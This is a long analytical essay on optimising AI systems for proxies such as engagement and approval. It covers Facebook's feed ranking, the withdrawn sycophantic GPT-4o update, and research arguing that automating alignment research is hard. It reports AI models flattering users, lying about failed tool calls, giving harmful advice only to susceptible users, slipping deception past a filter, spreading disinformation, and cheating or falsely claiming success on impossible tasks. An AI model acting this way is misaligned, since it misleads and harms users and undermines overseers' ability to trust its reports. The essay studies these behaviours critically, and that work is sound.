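Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the experiment in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had asked users whether some of the posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had reached many people, which alarmed some employees. A team of engineers and data scientists then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down the feed.

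As in reward modelling, people judged examples and a model learned to predict their judgements. Facebook then used the predictions to choose among existing posts, rather than to train a system to write better ones. This is closer to best-of-n sampling than to reinforcement learning. Facebook also had to weigh these predictions against learned predictions of engagement.

In early tests, the new ranking made objectionable posts less visible, but users opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each visit a session, and its executives closely watch the number of sessions. According to an internal summary, the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a milder version, which demoted more posts, but each by less. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

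A simple rule shows how the two versions could have such different effects, although Facebook's real formula is not public. Let $e$ be a post's predicted engagement and $b$ the predicted chance that users would call it bad for the world. The feed ranks posts by

$$s = \begin{cases}(1-\delta)\,e & \text{if } b > \tau\\ e & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold for demoting a post and $\delta$ is the strength of the demotion. The milder version lowers both. Suppose a post that exceeds the threshold has an engagement score of 100 and a harmless post has a score of 50. If $\delta = 0.8$, the first post drops to 20 and the harmless one overtakes it. If $\delta = 0.3$, it drops only to 70 and stays ahead. The mild rule lets a harmless post overtake a bad one only if it is at least 70% as engaging. This loses little engagement, but the most engaging bad posts stay near the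 top.

### Was the prediction poor or the price too high?

The experiment could have disappointed Facebook if the model predicted harm poorly, or if it predicted harm well but using it required a trade-off the company would not accept.

There is little evidence of how accurately the model predicted users' judgments, because Roose and colleagues give no error rate. They also don't say how far sessions fell. The model learned what users *consider* bad for the world, which may differ from what does harm. For example, a user may call an accurate post bad because it embarrasses their party. But the team was satisfied with the results apart from the fall in sessions, so the model seems to have worked well enough for its purpose.

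The two problems may be connected. If the model wrongly demoted harmless posts that people enjoyed, some sessions were lost without any benefit, and a more accurate model would have lost fewer. But if people open the app partly for posts that they themselves call bad, demoting those posts would reduce sessions even if the model's predictions were better. The finding about posts with a wide reach suggests that this caused some of the loss.

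There is stronger evidence that the fall in sessions mattered, because the internal summary gives it as the reason for trying another approach. Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the news feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority to make decisions. Engagement could still have been one reason among several, and the sources' lack of authority would not explain the wording of the summary.

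Facebook did briefly accept a larger change. After the presidential election of November 2020, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets such as CNN and The New York Times more visible and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, although its effect on time spent on Facebook was unclear. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make it permanent.

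### What people engage with and what they say they want

Facebook's experiment is known only from news reports, but researchers have since published research on the same conflict. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Twitter's feed for 806 users in February 2023. One version contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

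Overall, users valued the tweets chosen for engagement slightly more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they valued the engagement-based selection less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets in that selection were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking, even though users said they preferred the recent tweets when the subject was politics.

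*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that the ranking on X (formerly Twitter) amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. This may happen because people reply to posts they object to. If an angry reply counts as engagement, the system will show the user more posts like it. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

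Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the users' answers, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had rated. Because this feed didn't rely on a model's predictions, it shows what a perfect predictor of users' wishes would have chosen from those tweets. It contained less anger and partisan content than the engagement-based feed, but about as much hostility towards the other political side. Nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the user's own side.

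A reward model that predicts users' wishes perfectly could therefore still give them a one-sided feed. Milli and colleagues got better results when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The result is tentative, because a real platform can choose from far more than 20 tweets. The feed was also simulated, so nobody knows whether people would have used it for as long.

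A company can use predicted survey answers to rank posts without necessarily losing users. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can make users more likely to return. But these surveys typically ask how interested a user is in a post, and an interesting post can still be bad for the world. Survey answers are also harder to predict than clicks because they are much scarcer. A model may therefore predict social value poorly because it has too little data, as the critic of Christiano's argument about measurable goals suggested.

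### Removing hostile posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when real users see fewer hostile posts. Affective polarisation means dislike of people who support the other party. The researchers recruited 1,256 Americans who used X during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

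The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds the extension did not alter.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Participants also reported their feelings through the extension while they used X, and reducing hostile posts made them less angry and less sad. The effects on mood had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

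The next table shows how much people used X.

| | Control | Fewer hostile posts | Control | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Posts shared | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |
| Posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |

Neither these differences nor the effect on time spent was statistically significant. But sharing and liking rose when feeds had more hostile posts and fell when they had fewer, as one would expect if hostility attracts engagement. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people in that version whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, though the effect was small.

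An experiment on toxic posts in general found a clearer drop in engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide such posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms, looked at less content and saw fewer advertisements. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) puts the drop in daily time on Facebook at about 9%. The users' own posts also became less toxic. Engagement may have fallen more than in Piccardi and colleagues' reordering experiment because this one hid posts outright, covered more than politics and lasted longer.

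### Five ranking methods over six months

Most of these experiments removed something from the feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five rankings that promoted or added good content, some of which also demoted or replaced other posts. They chose three through a competition among researchers and selected the other two themselves. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankings for desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample was 9,386 people, including a control group of 2,729.

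| Ranking | Change to the feed | Fall in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same and moves insults and outrage down | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
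| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts about political or social issues with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds articles from 95 reliable sources of varied political leanings | 0.044 |

The five rankings reduced polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. This change is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed.

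The change in ranking reduced active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier between social good and business, the set of designs where improving one must worsen the other. If X's ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, a change made for social reasons should not have increased it. The researchers say in their summary, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, that they don't know why the platforms differed.

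People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankings. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because the new posts displaced ones that people valued. Add News was one of the best rankings for reducing polarisation but one of the worst for users' experience. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking reduced polarisation almost as much without a significant decline in reported experience.

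Northwestern University (2026) reports that in a more recent experiment on Bluesky, another social network, a ranking designed to limit the influence of a small number of extreme users consistently reduced exposure to toxic posts. After the election, people with this feed enjoyed the platform more than people with an engagement-based one. However, a platform that sells advertising depends more directly on the time users spend than on their enjoyment.

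### Competing with a feed built for engagement

A commenter called Ofer on Clarke's 2020 post used the Facebook feed as an example of a problem for safer systems. A system that chose posts in a roughly human way would have to be competitive with one optimised for business metrics, such as time spent or profit. Facebook's choice fits this prediction. The strong demotion was more effective against objectionable posts but reduced the number of sessions, so the company adopted a milder version that gave up some of the benefit.

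The later experiments suggest that the loss of engagement from a better feed can be small, but they do not show that a company would ignore that loss. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people shown fewer hostile posts had 2.6% fewer sessions than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only a few hundred people in each group. A platform with two billion users can reliably measure a much smaller loss, and even a small percentage of its advertising revenue is a large sum.

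In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension took the 30 to 50 posts that a platform had already selected and reordered, removed or added some, so much of the resulting feed still came from the engagement-based system it was being compared with. The small changes in time spent are good evidence about adding a social goal to such a system, but a platform that stopped predicting engagement altogether might lose far more of its users' time.

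Some of the lost time goes to competitors. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on three platforms, people spent more time on other social media. Clarke calls this a collective action problem, because a company that acts alone loses users to rivals that do not. A rule that applied to every platform would prevent that part of the loss, so an experiment on one platform can overstate how much time the whole industry would lose from the same change.

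The benefits may also be larger when a whole platform changes. A desktop browser extension doesn't change the feeds on people's phones, and it gives politicians and journalists no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect that less polarised users would share less polarising material and that authors would adapt to a ranking that favoured constructive posts. Authors might also learn to write posts that the model rates as constructive but that aren't, which would be a form of overoptimisation. Members of the team are now building such feeds for Bluesky, where users can choose which feed to use.

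## Language models trained on approval, sales and votes

Companies can also reward a language model for approval or sales, and the model can then learn to write whatever earns them, including flattery and false claims. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with a new version of GPT-4o, which it had trained partly on ChatGPT users' ratings and withdrew within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update

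OpenAI wanted an update to GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's personality more intuitive and effective, but it made the model sycophantic, or inclined to win approval by telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

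OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

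A simple calculation shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer $a$ points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer $b$ points ahead. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by

$$(1-w)\,a - w\,b$$

which is positive only while $w < a/(a+b)$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the limit is 60%. Starting from a weight of 50%, a change that adds seven points leaves the candid answer ahead, but two such changes put the flattering one in front. Training then favours flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

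In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy. The attempt to improve the model's personality may also have contributed. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, points to such an effect.

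OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on prepared tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the small number of users who received it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

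The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the problem because they measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The thumbs-up ratings were also the new training signal. Ngo had hoped that people would judge finished systems by more careful feedback than the kind used in training, but here some of the same feedback was used for both. The expert testers provided a more independent check.

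OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems such as deception block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which might discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but not flattery they continue to enjoy.

### Aiming at the most susceptible users

Five months before the update, researchers had produced much more harmful behaviour with the same kind of feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. After each round of conversations, they applied KTO, a method that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. KTO suits thumbs-up data because it does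 not need two answers to the same question. They repeated this process until the ratings stopped rising.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
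| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Llama had already received safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all these conversations, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

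In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The other users seemed independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

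Targeting makes sense as a way to raise ratings. Let $p$ be the share of susceptible users, $g$ the rating gained by giving one of them a harmful answer, and $l$ the rating lost by giving one to anybody else. Then

$$\text{harm everyone: } pg - (1-p)\,l \qquad\qquad \text{harm only the susceptible: } pg$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $g = l = 1$, giving harmful answers to everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96, while giving them only to susceptible users raises it by 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart can therefore raise its average rating by giving harmful answers only to susceptible users, however small that group is.

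Targeted harm is also hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored the same as before training on two standard sycophancy tests and one toxicity test. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning, the text nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

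The experiment shows what a model learns from such ratings, but it doesn't measure how many real people would give them. The researchers told the simulated users how to react, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a user study by Wen and others (2024) in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions. They also argue that annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it.

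### Winning customers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience rather than please one user at a time. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Both were instructed to stay true to the source material. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini, playing each of 20 characters, chose between them.

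The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. The quantities to minimise are

$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(m_{\text{win}} \mid a)\big], \qquad L_{\text{TFB}} = L_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big]$$

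where $a$ is the source material, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two versions, $m_{\text{win}}$ is the preferred one, and $t_i$ is what audience member $i$ thought. The weight $\lambda$ is 1. Neither method uses a separate reward model, because the audience's choices directly select what the model imitates.

The table shows the results on new products, candidates and articles. A gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. The other columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

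| Training run | Sales gain | Misrepresentation | Vote gain | Disinformation in campaign statements | Engagement gain | Disinformation in posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.9 → 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 5.4 | 1.7 → 4.0 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 2.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 |
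| Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation almost tripled with text feedback. One post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, although the article had reported at least 78. Disinformation and populist language both rose in all four election runs. In one Qwen run, populist language rose from 26.7% to 30.0% of statements. In the sales task, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

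El and Zou's best-known figures make the link between performance gains and deception look more consistent than it was. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The election figures combine Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from a single run.

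A model can learn to persuade people better without making more false claims. Llama won more engagement while its posts contained less disinformation. In sales, misrepresentation rose most in the Qwen run that gained almost nothing and least in the Llama run with the largest gain.

### Simulated audiences and automated judges

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Averaged over the four runs, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. But election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%, whereas it had risen by 22.1% with the first audience. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation again rose with text feedback, from 2.7% to 4.8%, but not with rejection fine-tuning.

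Neither audience could check a claim or experience the consequences of believing it. A real customer who buys a silicone case and receives a plastic one may return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrications in this way. They also tested one sales model on 38 people, who preferred its pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This confirms that the pitches were more persuasive, but the participants never saw whether the claims in them were true.

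The automated judge is also a rough measure of honesty. It counts any figure that does not appear in the source as disinformation, so it would flag a correct number from the model's training data and miss a false claim that contains no numbers. People checked 20 examples for each of the five kinds of misbehaviour and mostly agreed with the judge. But with only ten negative examples of each kind, they could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be enough to account for most of the flagged sales pitches. However, a false-alarm rate that stayed the same would not explain an increase after training.

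El and Zou also did not train a control group on randomly chosen messages, so their results don't show how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from fine-tuning itself. The models were small. They also trained GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, for sales and social media, but they report only its win rates, not its honesty. OpenAI's training service accepted the data for those two tasks but rejected the election data as unsafe.

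### Rewarding candour instead

A training technique fails on safety if developers reward safe behaviour and do not get it. In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users rewarded encouragement and agreement, and the model provided both. The training worked, but it had the wrong objective. In El and Zou's study, audiences rewarded persuasion, and nothing in the training penalised false claims. Testing whether the technique can produce honesty would require rewarding honesty, which neither study did.

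For its next major model, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also gave the model tasks it could not complete, such as browsing with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The table compares the results with those of earlier models. Lower numbers are better.

| Test | Earlier model | GPT-5 |
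|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score | 0.145 (GPT-4o) | 0.052 |
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks | 47% (o3) | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% (o3) | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, missing images | 87% (o3) | 9% |

(GPT-5 includes a fast model and a reasoning model. The first row is for the fast one and the others are for the reasoning one, whose own sycophancy score was 0.040.)

The tasks with broken tools resemble the booking task in Williams and colleagues' experiment. There, the simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and Llama learned to lie about them. OpenAI instead rewarded the model for admitting the problem, and GPT-5 lied much less than its predecessor. This is not a controlled comparison, because GPT-5 differed from the earlier models in many other ways, but it suggests that the choice of reward mattered more than any general weakness of the technique on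 honesty.

GPT-5's improvement may be narrower than it appears from these figures, because all three deception tests resemble situations it had trained on. On AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models recognise questions they cannot answer, GPT-5 improved only from 44% to 53%. OpenAI also doesn't state whether the sycophancy test used the same grader as the training. If it did, part of the gain could be overoptimisation. However, sycophancy also fell in early A/B tests with real users, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so the effect was not limited to prepared conversations.

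Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training on user feedback, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The safety data taught the model how to answer other people's questions, but user ratings still rewarded it for harming susceptible users.

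They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task it only changed the form of the deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began questioning whether the user should travel at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned bad behaviour from borderline ones that passed. The technique failed where the judge could not reliably recognise harm, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

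### Flattery and engagement in newer models

Developers have since reported further progress. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test of emotional reliance on the chatbot. After OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts, answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations dropped by 65% to 80%. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but has a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. This matters because a fair test of sycophancy, like one of refusals, has to measure errors in both directions.

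In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra handled emotional reliance among users under 18 better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test uses deliberately difficult conversations, so it does not show how often problems occur in ordinary use. In these comparisons, companies tested their models against their own earlier ones, so the results do not show whether one company's models flatter less than another's. They do suggest that flattery need not increase with capability, although it did across the models that Ren and colleagues tested in 2024.

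It is harder to find out how much reducing sycophancy lowers engagement. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that users liked the sycophantic model, but it gave no figures for approval, usage or sycophancy. For GPT-5, OpenAI published the fall in sycophancy from its A/B tests. Such tests also record ratings and usage, but the system card's section on sycophancy omits those results. Without them, readers can't tell whether people used the less flattering model less.

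Removing flattery might reduce engagement partly by cutting usage that harms users. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and others, which reports that sycophantic AI promotes dependence. Dependent users may come back more often. OpenAI already accepts some loss of this kind of usage, since ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break during long sessions. If OpenAI published ratings and return visits for both groups in the GPT-5 test, outsiders could compare the commercial and safety results of the same change, as Facebook did privately when it weighed objectionable posts against sessions.

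## Automated research on safety and on capabilities

AI companies now use language models to do part of their research on AI. Some of that research makes models more capable, and some aims to make them safer. If models trained with present techniques were good at the capability work but poor at the safety work, AI systems would gain power faster than people learned to control them.

### Tasks on which people are systematically wrong

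In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that safety research will be unusually hard to automate. They examine a plan in which today's AI agents help people study the next, slightly more capable generation. If that generation seems safe, it joins the research and helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the work each time. Before each release, somebody has to make what the paper calls an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

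Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents doing the research are not scheming, they could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong.

Their argument depends on how people judge different tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but people do some of them very well, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to specify what makes something look like a bus. Fuzzy tasks cause problems when human judgement is systematically flawed, because a model can learn the pattern in the errors. Burns and colleagues found systematic errors much more damaging than random ones.

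According to Bowkis and colleagues, these tasks are more common in safety research than in capability research. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance. They cannot measure this directly, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models deliberately made deceptive, and then have to judge what the results imply about the real system.

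Training AI systems on human approval can make their errors harder to find. If reviewers catch arithmetic mistakes but overlook badly chosen test cases, training will remove the arithmetic mistakes and leave the bad test cases. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents can also write more papers than people have time to read, and in future their arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

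Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models sometimes cheat or lie when they cannot do the work. But the tasks had clear success criteria and the testers caught the errors, so the claim about undetected errors in safety research remains a prediction.

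### Ten papers with the same assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave.

Suppose the risk of scheming looks like 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no information. With $q$ as that chance, $p_0$ as the original risk and $p_1$ as the risk if the theory is true, the overall risk is

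$$P(\text{scheming}) = (1-q)\,p_1 + q\,p_0 = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 5\%$$

Treating the papers as independent would therefore make the risk look about fifty times smaller than it is. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly help.

Human researchers share assumptions, but agents built from one model also share weights and training data, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide. Bowkis and colleagues point out that forecasters and safety engineers face the same problem, and suggest borrowing methods such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

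### When a trial is too dangerous

In most sciences, repeated trials eventually correct poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905, and the mistake had done little damage. But if people wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it, when the harm could be catastrophic.

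This problem is separate from fuzziness, since a catastrophe may be easy to recognise. The careful deployment feedback that Ngo placed some hope in would arrive too late for the most dangerous failures.

The argument applies only to failures that people cannot reverse. Developers can still learn a good deal from reversible mistakes, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew within days. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test safety methods on today's weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often obvious, but doubt that the results will hold for systems more capable than people. Lessons may carry over if each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, but a new ability could invalidate many earlier results at once.

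They see two ways to train agents for this work without relying on human approval of the final result. One is to train on a related task that has known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agent becomes better at designing new ones. This works only if the existing tests measure honesty, and researchers who cannot judge the new tests cannot tell whether the skill has transferred. The other is scalable oversight, which includes debate between AI systems and the recursive reward modelling that Leike and colleagues proposed. These methods often break a hard question into easier parts, but some parts will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately deceptive model reveals about a real one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

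### Carlsmith's cautious optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about many of the same problems but thinks people have a real chance of overcoming them. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up" research** has a precise score, such as how well a model predicts text or how rarely it flatters users.
- **Normal science** requires people to interpret results and choose experiments, but new data or formal proof can correct them. Biology, physics and mathematics belong here.
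- **Conceptual research** offers no data or proof that could settle a question when people need the answer. They can only think and argue about it, as in philosophy.

Capability research has many numerical scores, but Carlsmith notes that it also requires the kind of judgement used in normal science. He says the same of much safety research, including Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments. Such safety research is in some ways easier than biology, because researchers can examine and alter every part of a neural network and run experiments at computer speed. Safety experiments also often need less computing power than capability experiments.

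Commercial incentives should also help, because companies want AI systems that can cure diseases and devise business strategies, and they will have to learn to evaluate that work too. The methods they develop might also work for safety research. However, companies may automate capability research long before biology, in which case the methods would come too late. Mistakes in safety research may also be harder to recover from, since a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

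Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which includes identifying new threats and combining evidence into a safety case. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of it themselves to build an AI system as good as the best human safety researchers. In the meantime, automated experiments could improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the system to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

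Carlsmith and the AISI researchers agree that a safety case requires judgement, and both want to practise on problems whose answers are already known. They differ more over routine experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a task that seems clear-cut, such as searching for misbehaviour, involves many small decisions about what to look for and how to interpret the findings. If errors in those decisions go unnoticed, more data may not correct them as reliably as Carlsmith expects. Carlsmith acknowledges that people usually have good reason to believe a human colleague is trying to do sound work, and that similar evidence about an AI system may be harder to get.

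### Repairing ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published an experiment on the part of safety research that is easiest to score. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, power seeking, privacy violations and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data.

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, shared results and received a score after every attempt. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents were not allowed to train it on text written by Claude or any other stronger model, so they could not succeed simply by having it copy a better-behaved model.

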